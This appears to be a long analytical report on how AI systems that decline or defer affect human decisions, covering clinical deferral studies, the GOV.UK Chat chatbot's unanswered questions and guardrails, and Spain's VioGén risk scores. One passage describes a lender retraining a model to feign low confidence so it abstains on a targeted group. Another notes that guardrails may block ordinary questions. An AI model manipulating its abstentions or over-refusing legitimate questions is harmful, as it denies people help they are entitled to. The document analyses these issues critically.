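Jabbour and colleagues estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the error rates and the accuracy are not exactly consistent.

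Clinicians without AI did not treat 31 of every 100 conditions that needed treatment. When the model deferred, they did not treat 42, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatment they had caused but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may well do more harm than an unnecessary one.

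The direction of the shift matters because patients get antibiotics only if a clinician orders them, so no treatment is the default. The tool's output contained no opinion on these conditions, and every clinician in the group had confirmed this, yet patients went without antibiotics more often than they had without the tool. Telling professionals that a system's output contains no opinion is apparently not enough to make them decide as they would without it.

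The hospital may still be better off with the model. The other 107 predictions were 91% accurate, and everybody with AI saw them. On these, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the deferral group. When the two sets of predictions are weighted by size, deferral gives the best overall result, with very roughly 77% correct decisions, compared with 75% when everything is shown and 73% without AI. However, the extra missed treatments fall on the conditions where the model deferred.

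### Why clinicians might treat less

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the knowledge check. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly once does not guarantee that someone will apply the answer six cases later. The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely if they come to mind easily. With a score for pneumonia on the screen and none for heart failure, pneumonia may have seemed the more likely cause.

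The experiment cannot separate the two, but a version in which the model defers on all three conditions at once could. If clinicians still undertreated patients, the visible scores could not be the reason.

Clinicians also rated the cases slightly harder when the model deferred. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with deferral. A case that seems harder could make a doctor either more careful or more hesitant.

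### How far to trust the result

The figure of 11 extra untreated conditions is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from comparing the deferral cases with the cases without AI, which every clinician did first. Tiredness or haste later in the 20-minute survey could account for some of the increase. Against this, the same clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments than before on conditions where they saw a score, though the model was helping them there. The study did randomly assign clinicians to see either all the predictions or deferrals. Comparing those two groups shows fewer false positives with deferral (41% against 55%) and practically no difference in false negatives (42% against 41%).

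The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, meaning whether clinicians correctly judged each condition to be present or absent. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% with deferral, so withholding the predictions almost restored the original level. But the deferral message appeared to change the kinds of mistakes clinicians made, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, and false ones fell from 28% to 21%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both point the same way as the treatment results. Clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to say that a condition was present.

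Previous use of AI may matter a good deal. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, false negatives rose by 13 percentage points with deferral, from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had, they rose by only 2 points, from 35% to 37%. Clinicians may learn with practice what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older, included more physicians and more men, and had a higher rate without deferral. The study was too small to test such differences formally. Length of training made little difference, with false negatives rising by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

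Finally, no patient's life depended on these answers, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A system in clinical use wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones with confidence. Its results would probably be worse than these.

If the effect is real, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it. Unlike in the case of the lapsed housing application, an identifiable person, the clinician, made the decision and can be asked why. But of the 42 conditions per 100 that went untreated after a deferral, about 31 would have gone untreated anyway. Nobody could tell from a single patient's chart whether the message made the difference, and the clinician may not know either.

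### An earlier, more favourable result

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message could help. They worked with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which contain no animal. Their system sorted the photographs and deferred to humans on the 1% where it was least reliable. They estimated that this would cut a month's work for human reviewers from 302 hours to about three.

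The researchers then recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. For a quarter of the photographs, participants got no information about the model. For the rest, they learned that it had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

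Seeing the model's prediction made participants less accurate on photographs that the model had got wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time on these photographs, compared with 50.6% otherwise. The photographs that the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so participants were least sure of themselves, and easiest to sway, when the model was mistaken.

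Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have helped because people inferred that the photograph was hard and concentrated more. They also doubted that the result would carry over to other data, tasks or levels of expertise, and in the hospital study it did not. There are several possible reasons for the difference. Bondi's participants had a single question to answer, so no other scores on the screen distracted them. Answering "no animal" took them as much effort as answering "animal", whereas a clinician who does nothing has in effect chosen no treatment. The comparisons also differ, since all of Bondi's participants knew they were working with an AI system and only the label on each photograph varied. Neither study supports the assumption that people ignore a deferral, but performance improved in Bondi's study and worsened in the hospital study.

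### The advice that the system still gives

When a system sometimes withholds advice, people may also treat its advice on other cases differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding. For each of eight decisions, participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice.

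The AI gave 213 participants advice on every decision. It showed the other 242 "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. These participants had read that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random to measure the effect of abstention itself, rather than of a rule for when to abstain. Everyone got sound advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

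The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 38.2% accepted the advice when the AI had always given advice, and 53.3% did when it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%. That drop was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Actual skill, measured by how often people's first choices were good, did not predict the reaction.

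Among the self-perceived experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice more than it increased acceptance. When their first choice had been poor, the two groups initially accepted advice at similar rates, 57% and 61%. The rate then fell to 41% among those who continued to get advice every time, while it was 67% among those who had experienced an abstention.

Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by the effort of repeatedly weighing a machine's opinion against one's own. Self-perceived experts reported less of this burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), and the others reported no change. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose. They also measured the burden after the decisions, so the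 ratings may partly reflect how people felt about the outcome.

The participants were not professionals, and the exercise took about fifteen minutes, but the result still makes it harder to judge a system by its average effect. A trial on a mixed group of staff could find no change even if confident employees listened to the tool more and unsure ones less.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system more when it admits what it doesn't know. Each participant rated 18 answers, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. People who saw refusals did not consider the other answers any more accurate than people who saw none did. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, but the refusals didn't lower their rating of the system as a whole, which was about the same in every group.

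Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only modestly, even when refusals were rare. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, an explanation raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The explanations were short statements that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. People with a strong need for definite answers gave better overall ratings to the system that never refused, and were somewhat worse at telling its true answers from its false ones.

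These ratings come from American internet users judging general-knowledge answers, so they do not show what a nurse or a caseworker would do after a refusal. They do suggest that users won't realize on their own that a system is being selective. Nahar and colleagues point out that a company that trains its models on users' ratings would also reward guesses over refusals.

### Choosing which cases to hand over

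The threshold also determines what kinds of cases people receive. Models tend to have lower confidence on cases that were rare in their training data, so they defer a disproportionate number of them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues measured this in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), using three common deferral methods on chest X-rays. The rare class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. Among 100 deferred X-rays, a radiologist would then find about 12 to 15 from the rare class instead of three.

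Pesenti and colleagues tested how an unusual mix of cases affects people by having 226 participants each classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some received a balanced set, and others received mostly one kind. Participants with a lopsided set made more mistakes on the common kind, whichever that was. The researchers liken them to students in a multiple-choice exam who begin to doubt themselves after answering "B" many times in a row. Studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite error, where people overlook something because it is rare. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a hospital, but with either one, a person's accuracy depends on the other cases in the pile, and the usual simulations leave that out.

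Instead of looking at the model's confidence, a system could withhold advice according to its effect on people. This is what Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) propose in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* For each case $x$, they estimate how often people go wrong without advice, $r_0(x)$, and with it, $r_1(x)$. The value of showing the advice is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

and the system shows it only where this is positive and large enough. In a task that involved spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always got it. Showing advice on the 30% of emails with the highest estimated value raised accuracy to about 81%. A rule that showed advice on the most uncertain emails never did better than showing none, because the difficulty of a case does not reveal whether advice will help.

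Those figures come from earlier recorded decisions. 545 new participants then tried the method on emails or blurred images. With images, people were right 80% of the time if the system chose when to show advice and 77% if they chose for themselves. With emails there was no clear difference, perhaps because people followed advice less often when they had not asked for it (85% of the time) than when they had (96%).

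The method also keeps part of the old assumption. Giacchetta and colleagues estimated $r_0$ from people who had worked without assistance, and they assume that a person's decision depends only on what that person sees in the current case. The finance experiment suggests otherwise, since two abstentions changed how people responded to advice on later decisions.

An institution could also abuse its control over which cases a model declines. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting anyone. The lender retrains its model to give artificially low confidence for that group, so the model abstains on their applications and the lender can blame uncertainty. An auditor can detect this by checking whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If its stated confidence for a set of applicants is 60% but it is right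 about 95% of them, someone has probably tampered with it. The proposed check uses cryptographic proofs so that the lender can keep the model confidential, but an applicant could not carry it out alone.

Such an audit would find nothing wrong with a model whose uncertainty was genuine but whose deferrals led clinicians to treat less. To detect this effect, a hospital has to compare clinicians who receive deferrals with similar clinicians who have no AI, which it cannot do once every clinician has the tool.

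## GOV.UK Chat and the questions it does not answer

Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat about a benefit and gets no answer can close the app, whereas a clinician who gets no prediction from a model still has a patient to treat. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the guidance on the British government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, first built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology and later moved it to Anthropic's Claude models.

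GDS opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. In those seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax, driving and transport, and benefits were the most popular topics. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), and using the chatbot is optional. GDS's August post, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), gave no newer usage figures.

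Other governments are building similar tools. Singapore's chatbot, described in CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026), is not meant to replace helplines or officers. The US chatbot can answer questions about eligibility but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

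### One question about Pension Credit

The government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" as one example of a question people might ask. Pension Credit tops up the income of poorer pensioners. The website explains what it is, but whether a particular person would get it depends on facts that the chatbot cannot look up. According to the *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025), the chatbot has no access to what people have told other government services.

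Suppose a retired man types in that question. Two GDS documents, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the official transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), describe the stages it would pass through. The documents do not make the order of the middle stages fully clear, but he could lose all or part of his answer at any of them.

GOV.UK Chat cannot find an answer that appears only on pages GDS has excluded. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that do not suit a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000.

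The software then checks his question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If he has added his phone number hoping for a call, it rejects the question and notifies him. A guardrail also blocks questions it classes as inappropriate.

A component called the question router uses a language model to classify the user's message, for example as a greeting or a request for advice or information, and to choose a type of response. "Would I get it?" is a borderline case. If the router treats it as a request for advice, GOV.UK Chat will not give that advice, although GDS wants the router to suggest something else the user can do.

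When guidance can answer a question, the system searches for passages with a similar meaning and ranks them, favouring current and relevant documents. Claude then writes a reply based only on those passages. If the search returns the wrong ones, Claude lacks the material to answer, even though the right page exists. If they cover only some of the question, GDS has the system give a "partial answer". The man might get an explanation of Pension Credit and a link to an eligibility checker, and have to work out the rest himself.

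Finally, a second guardrail uses a language model to check the finished reply for advice, tone and quality, and withholds it if it fails. If Claude told him that he would probably qualify, the guardrail might withhold the whole reply, including the explanation of the benefit.

GDS holds that a partial answer or none is better than misleading information. This preference is reasonable for benefits, because someone wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply, although someone who gets no answer may not apply either.

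### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots and summarised them in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. In the app survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. GDS lists only 45 responses to that survey, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people.

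The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. GDS does not say how many questions that percentage is based on. It reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study, and if the percentage comes from those, about 160 went unanswered.

GDS reported that GOV.UK Chat performed at the same level after the March opening as in the recent pilot. If all 15,000 questions from those seven weeks were in scope, a 12% non-answer rate would leave 1,800 unanswered, or about 37 a day. If only half were in scope, 900 of those would go unanswered, plus however many of the out-of-scope questions got no answer. If each of the app's 563,000 registered users asked one in-scope question a year, about 68,000 would go unanswered.

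The accuracy figure may apply only to questions that got an answer, though GDS does not specify this. If so, out of 1,000 in-scope questions the chatbot answers 880 and gets 792 fully right, which is 79% of the total. GDS notes that the answers assessors mark as inaccurate often address only part of the question. These partial answers presumably raise the answer rate while lowering the accuracy score.

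The answer rate also depends on what counts as "in scope". If GDS treats a question as out of scope when GOV.UK has no guidance on it, gaps in the guidance never lower the rate.

### Why a question gets no answer

When guidance is missing, only the responsible department can write it. But a system can also reply that it lacks information when the website has it. Pete Kowalczyk, who works on government chat tools, describes an example in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*. His team reviewed 200 real questions and answers from a system of the same general type as GOV.UK Chat, connected to all of GOV.UK. One user asked for the State Pension age. The system replied that it did not have specific information and linked to an online checker, when it could have answered that the age was 66 for most people. GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that some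 questions failed in an early trial of GOV.UK Chat itself because the relevant page was too long for the software.

In the web pilot, some people phrased questions in a way that the chatbot could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer at all. GDS then had it ask clarifying questions. The 88% dates from after this change, but GDS published no earlier rate, so it is impossible to tell how much the change helped. In tests described in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), GDS also found that some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had made a mistake in asking. Someone who believes this might keep rewording a question that no page on GOV.UK answers.

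Rewording a request for advice will not help, because GDS has decided that the chatbot should not give advice. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot cannot offer.

Safety rules are the hardest cause of unanswered questions to assess from outside. GDS counted 508 attempts in the two pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply, and the guardrails stopped them all. GDS did not report how many ordinary questions the guardrails also blocked. People who need help from the state often have to mention violence, discrimination or immigration, and an automatic filter can mistake their questions for inappropriate ones.

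Another tool provides some evidence of this. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, ran thousands of questions about British government services through commercial software that scores text for bias. The ten questions with the highest scores were all harmless. Three were about discrimination at work, and the others mentioned age or named a country. GDS uses different filters, so this result shows only how such a mistake could happen.

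The man asking about Pension Credit would need to know why the system did not answer before choosing what to do. He could reword an unclear question, but if he wants advice he should phone somebody. GDS says it tells users when it rejects a question because of personal data. Its public descriptions are less clear about whether users can tell the other reasons apart.

### The case for declining

General chatbots almost never decline such questions. In a study from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, Majithia and colleagues tested 11 language models. They used an AI model to generate 22,066 questions with reference answers from GOV.UK pages, then put 7,355 of the questions to most of the models and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models.

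The models abstained on 0% to 1.37% of questions. The software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.67% of genuine answers, so for all but one model the abstention rate was hard to distinguish from zero.

Many of the answers were good, but some were badly wrong. The Open Data Institute's summary of the research gives several examples. One model's answer limited Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who had died, when it is for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Another model advised a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. A third wrongly advised that a court order was needed to add a former partner's name to a birth certificate, which could have cost someone a lot of money unnecessarily.

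The researchers generated every question from a page that answered it, so a perfect system would not have declined any, and the low abstention rate is not a fault in itself. But the models made mistakes and hardly ever warned that they might not know. The study also tested the models without a search engine, and real users ask messier questions, so its 1.37% is not directly comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 12%. GDS reports that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but its summary gives no figures for the comparison.

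General chatbots also limit what GDS can achieve by declining, because a person who gets no answer from GOV.UK Chat could still get a wrong one elsewhere. She can put the same question to a general chatbot and will almost certainly get a reply. She may well prefer even a false reply to a refusal, as people did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

### Partial answers

A partial answer can be a good compromise if it makes clear what is missing. Otherwise, the system is withholding information without telling the user, who then has no reason to look further.

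*The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, recounts an apparent example that The Times found around the launch. A tester asked what would happen to tax-free childcare if someone's income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the person would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. In fact, eligibility ends when a person's expected adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, goes over £100,000. The conclusion might have been right for that person, who would have been exactly at the limit, but a parent who relied on it could lose the benefit with the next small pay rise.

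Standard accuracy scores are poor at separating this kind of omission from an error. Majithia and colleagues split the reference answer into $K$ facts and the model's answer into $\hat K$ claims. They then counted the claims that the reference supports, $S$, and calculated

$$P = \frac{S}{\hat K} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the model's claims that have support, and $R$ is the share of the reference answer that the model covered. Suppose the reference has eight facts. A model that gives four of them and nothing else has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, so it scores 0.67. A model that gives all eight and adds eight unsupported claims has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, and also scores 0.67. The first answer omits half of what the person needs, while the second may mislead her. The score also doesn't measure whether the model said its answer was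 incomplete.

### Who finds out, and where people can go

GDS is in a good position to learn which questions fail. It keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and its chatbot team has an administrative site for observing how people use the system, as its technical guide *Support GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. Specialists from other departments have helped assess answers, and departments can test the chatbot on a separate site.

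Unanswered questions are less certain to lead to new guidance. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS reminded departments that the chatbot can only be as good as what they publish. But GDS's accounts of the project describe the logs mainly as a way to improve the software, and do not mention a routine for sending unanswered questions to the department that could write the missing page. GDS also rules out fixes aimed at single queries, because each improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. That is sensible for software, but a missing page has to be written individually. If 500 people ask about the same missing guidance, their questions could stay in the logs without reaching anyone able to write it.

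Outsiders can learn much less. GDS publishes documentation for the chatbot's code under an open licence, but according to *Application: govuk-chat* some configuration files are in a private repository. The documentation does not specify whether these include the guardrails' instructions. The transparency record dates from October 2025 and describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. Under "Appeals and review", GDS wrote that the tool neither makes nor assists any decisions. This is correct in that a department decides each benefit claim. But someone who never claims gets no decision, so a duty to give reasons for decisions would not help them. The complaint routes in the privacy notice deal only with personal data.

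In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate GOV.UK Chat was and what safeguards would keep its answers reliable. Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2026) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence: Public Sector*, discussing testing, guardrails and attempts to get around those guardrails. Neither the question nor the reply covered people the chatbot did not answer.

Such a person can still search the website or ring a helpline. The official user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains how to check an answer and start a new chat, but not what to do if there is no answer. GDS wants the chatbot to be able to hand people over to departmental staff, within the same conversation where possible. In December 2025 it said it was exploring this, and in March 2026 it called this a longer-term plan. People seem to want it. Under the December post, one reader asked for an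 adviser to help with a tax return, and GDS staff replied with a link to the tax authority's contact page.

A handover would need staff to take the questions, although the government hopes the chatbot will reduce calls. This should be manageable at the spring 2026 volume of 37 unanswered questions a day, since some government call centres take roughly 100,000 calls a day. A handover would also show departments which questions their guidance doesn't answer.

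The largest unknown is what people did after the chatbot failed to answer them. GDS analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot, but its summary does not report this. People may have found the right page, telephoned, asked another chatbot or given up. The difference matters most for benefits that people have to claim. According to the government's press release, pensioners often miss out on money because they do not know about it or find the process daunting. If the retired man gives up, he gets no Pension Credit, and the department has no application to show that anything went wrong. GDS could survey people straight after a non-answer, but it would miss those who had already closed the app.

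## VioGén: what follows from a low risk score in Spanish policing

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police use VioGén to estimate how likely he is to attack her again. Unlike GOV.UK Chat, which sometimes gives no answer, VioGén always gives a score. In about 85% of active cases the score is low, and the police then mostly give advice and stay in touch, so a low score has much the same effect as no answer.

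The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The software does not use machine learning, and its cut-offs stay fixed as it runs, according to the ministry's current protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

### From 35 answers to a risk level

An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources such as witnesses and police records, and completes a form with 35 risk indicators. These include the use of a weapon, the man's jealousy, addictions or suicide threats, and whether the woman has recently told him she wants to leave.

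Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the calculation as a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the officer marks indicator $i$ as present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that indicator. In the version of the form that the police replaced in 2019, the highest possible score was about 77. A score of up to 9.4 meant "risk not appreciated", which English-language reports call negligible. Up to 21.9 was low, up to 34.7 was medium, up to 45.3 was high, and anything above that was extreme. The 2019 version added a separate estimate of homicide risk, which can raise the risk level.

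The designers chose these cut-offs with the aim of having few false negatives at the bottom of the scale, scoring most serious cases above medium, and matching the number of cases at each level to the resources for protection. Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. This seems too strong, since the cut-offs are fixed and the number of women at medium or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But if staffing helped to determine the cut-offs, a low score is partly a judgment that other women had a stronger claim on a limited number of officers, and not only a sign that this woman is safe.

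The officer can mark an indicator as unknown. Only indicators marked as present add to the total, so an unknown answer presumably has the same effect on the score as a "no". A woman from a village in southern Spain described this effect in the 2024 New York Times investigation *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. She repeatedly got low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she found a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

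### What the police do at each level

The protocol sets compulsory measures for each level, in addition to those for the levels below. The case numbers in the last column are from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Main police measures | Next review within | Active cases, 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force | 89,006 |
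| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school; company at court if there may be a risk | 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for a tracking device | 7 days | 988 |
| Extreme | Permanent guard for the woman; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 23 |

The review interval can matter even at the medium level. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports on a woman who went to the police in Benalmádena in January 2025. She got a medium score, and a court refused her a restraining order. Three weeks later, before her 30-day review was due, she died in a fire that her former partner allegedly started. With a high score she would have had a review within a week, though nobody can know whether it would have saved her.

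At the low risk level, the police can also make a case inactive and stop following it. They may do this if no court measures are in force and the officer sees no conditions that could lead to another attack. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the court declined to order protection.

Officers can raise the level if they have evidence that the form does not capture. They cannot lower it.

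### Lobna Hemid's low score

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their flat near Madrid. She went to the police, where an officer filled in the VioGén form and the system gave her a low risk score. Hemid went home without further police protection, and her husband left custody the next day. She obtained a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends told The New York Times that he largely ignored it. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Seven weeks after the beating, her husband stabbed her to death.

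The officer could have raised the score. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours said that nobody had interviewed them. Her case might therefore reflect a poor investigation as much as a poor formula. The family cannot tell the two apart because the police have not released the completed form.

Officers keep the automatic score about 95% of the time. Officials gave the newspaper this figure in 2024, but Eticas traces it to a 2014 doctoral thesis, written five years before the police adopted the current form. The figure can't establish whether officers defer to the machine out of automation bias, though it is often taken as proof that they do. Officers can't lower a score they think is too high, so the figure doesn't capture that kind of disagreement. They also supply all 35 answers themselves, and may agree with the score because it reflects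 a judgement they had already made.

Workload probably plays a part too. A police union told the newspaper that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a score creates work for that officer or for colleagues, while accepting a low one adds almost nothing. Ujué Agudo, who researches how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the system's. This would also let the ministry measure how often the score changes an officer's mind.

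### What deaths among women with low scores can show

By 2024 the ministry had counted 247 women killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. It declined to disclose their scores. The New York Times found scores for 98 murdered women in reports by a judicial agency from 2010 to 2022, and VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

Of the murdered women, 56% had low scores. An error rate would instead measure what share of all women with low scores were murdered. In 2024, 83% of the 92,000 active cases were at the two lowest risk levels. If VioGén assigned scores at random, about 83% of the murdered women should have had low scores too. Only 56% did, so women with low scores were apparently less likely to be murdered than the rest.

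A rough calculation shows how this fits with so many deaths. Suppose the 83% applies to all 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, and the 56% to all 247 deaths.

| VioGén level | Women | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 676,000 | 139 | 2.1 |
| Medium or above | 138,000 | 108 | 7.8 |

On these assumptions, the death rate is almost four times as high in the second row as in the first, but most of the deaths are in the first row because it includes so many more women. The ratio between the rates is very uncertain. In 2015, 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, and using that share would raise the ratio to about twelve. A snapshot of active cases is also a poor guide to the scores women got when they first reported, because the police reassess cases over time.

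Even with the right denominator, VioGén would be hard to judge from these deaths. Women with higher scores got more protection, which may have saved some of them. If so, the difference in danger between the two rows was larger than the difference in deaths, and the tool sorts cases better than the table suggests. Testing this would require comparing similar women with and without protection. Eticas cites researchers who consider such a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons.

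The ministry's figures on further harm are more informative because they are percentages of the women at each risk level. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The true rates are probably higher, because some women do not go back to the police, and those who got little help the first time may have less reason to.

A lower cut-off would catch more of these cases but require more police checks. If the police gave every low-risk case the measures for medium risk, the number of cases needing at least those checks would be about seven times the number now rated medium risk. Francisco Javier Curto, a Guardia Civil commander in Seville, told the newspaper that his area gets about 20 new cases a day and that protecting every victim would be impossible.

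### The case for the system

The ministry argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and the designers' results support this. The designers report that their homicide estimate identifies 84% of the women who are later killed and correctly clears 60% of the others. Of every 10,000 women who report violence, about three are later killed. The estimate would flag two or three of them, along with about 4,000 women whose partners do not kill them. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

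Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has advised on VioGén from the start, thinks it should be judged on new assaults instead. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that VioGén scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on the area under the curve when its designers tested it. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen woman whose partner attacked her again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman whose partner did not. A coin toss would give 0.5, so VioGén is clearly better than chance, but it often ranks the two women the wrong way round.

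According to the government, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén and works for the ministry, believes there would be more violence and more killings without the system. This is plausible, since before VioGén a woman's protection depended heavily on the experience of the officer on duty. But courts, laws and women's willingness to report may also have changed over those years, so the fall does not measure what the software contributed. A fair comparison would require figures on the cases that unaided officers would have missed, and nobody seems to have them.

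### An audit without access

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered to audit the system confidentially and free of charge. The ministry agreed to a meeting only after a member of parliament helped, and the audit never took place. Eticas then studied the system from outside with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence. It used public judicial records on 126 women whose partners had killed them after a police report, interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén, and surveyed seven lawyers.

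Eticas's best-known finding is that in 2021 only one in seven women who went to the police received effective protection. Eticas calculated this from official statistics, without needing access to the system. It counted protection as effective if the woman's risk level was medium or above, which was true of 12.9% of active cases, closer to one in eight. This definition leaves out court orders, such as the one Hemid obtained, and does not count police contact at the low level as effective protection.

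Eticas also states that murdered women without children had systematically received lower risk scores than those with children. The missing data affects this finding much more, because the public records did not contain VioGén scores. Eticas instead treated a case as a false negative if the woman had reported violence and had no protection order, which only a judge can grant. Only 21 of the women had no children, so the comparison is weak even as a measure of the whole system.

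López-Ossorio dismissed the audit because Eticas had not used VioGén's data. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. This is a reasonable objection to the finding about children, but the ministry itself had caused the lack of access. He also fears that an outside audit could endanger the women on file and compromise police procedures. A confidential audit might have addressed much of that concern.

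A simpler obstacle to challenging a score is not knowing it. Of the 31 women interviewed, 35% had never learned theirs. The women came from a survivors' network and do not represent all victims.

### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2, which took effect on 30 June. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol abolishes the "negligible" risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges that the old label was sometimes contradicted by serious attacks on women who had received it.

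For many women, the change may be mostly in name. VioGén rated about 85% of active cases as little risk in November 2024 and 85% as low risk in October 2025. The review intervals also look similar. *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* (Molina Sánchez, 2026) gives the earlier limits as 90 days for negligible risk and 60 for low. Under the new protocol, low-risk cases are reviewed within 90 days if no court measures are in force and within 60 if they are. Still, a judge may treat a woman at "low" risk differently from one for whom the police detected no appreciable risk.

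Other changes could make more difference. They require officers to collect more information, agree a personal safety plan with the woman, and tell her both her risk level and the main reasons for it.

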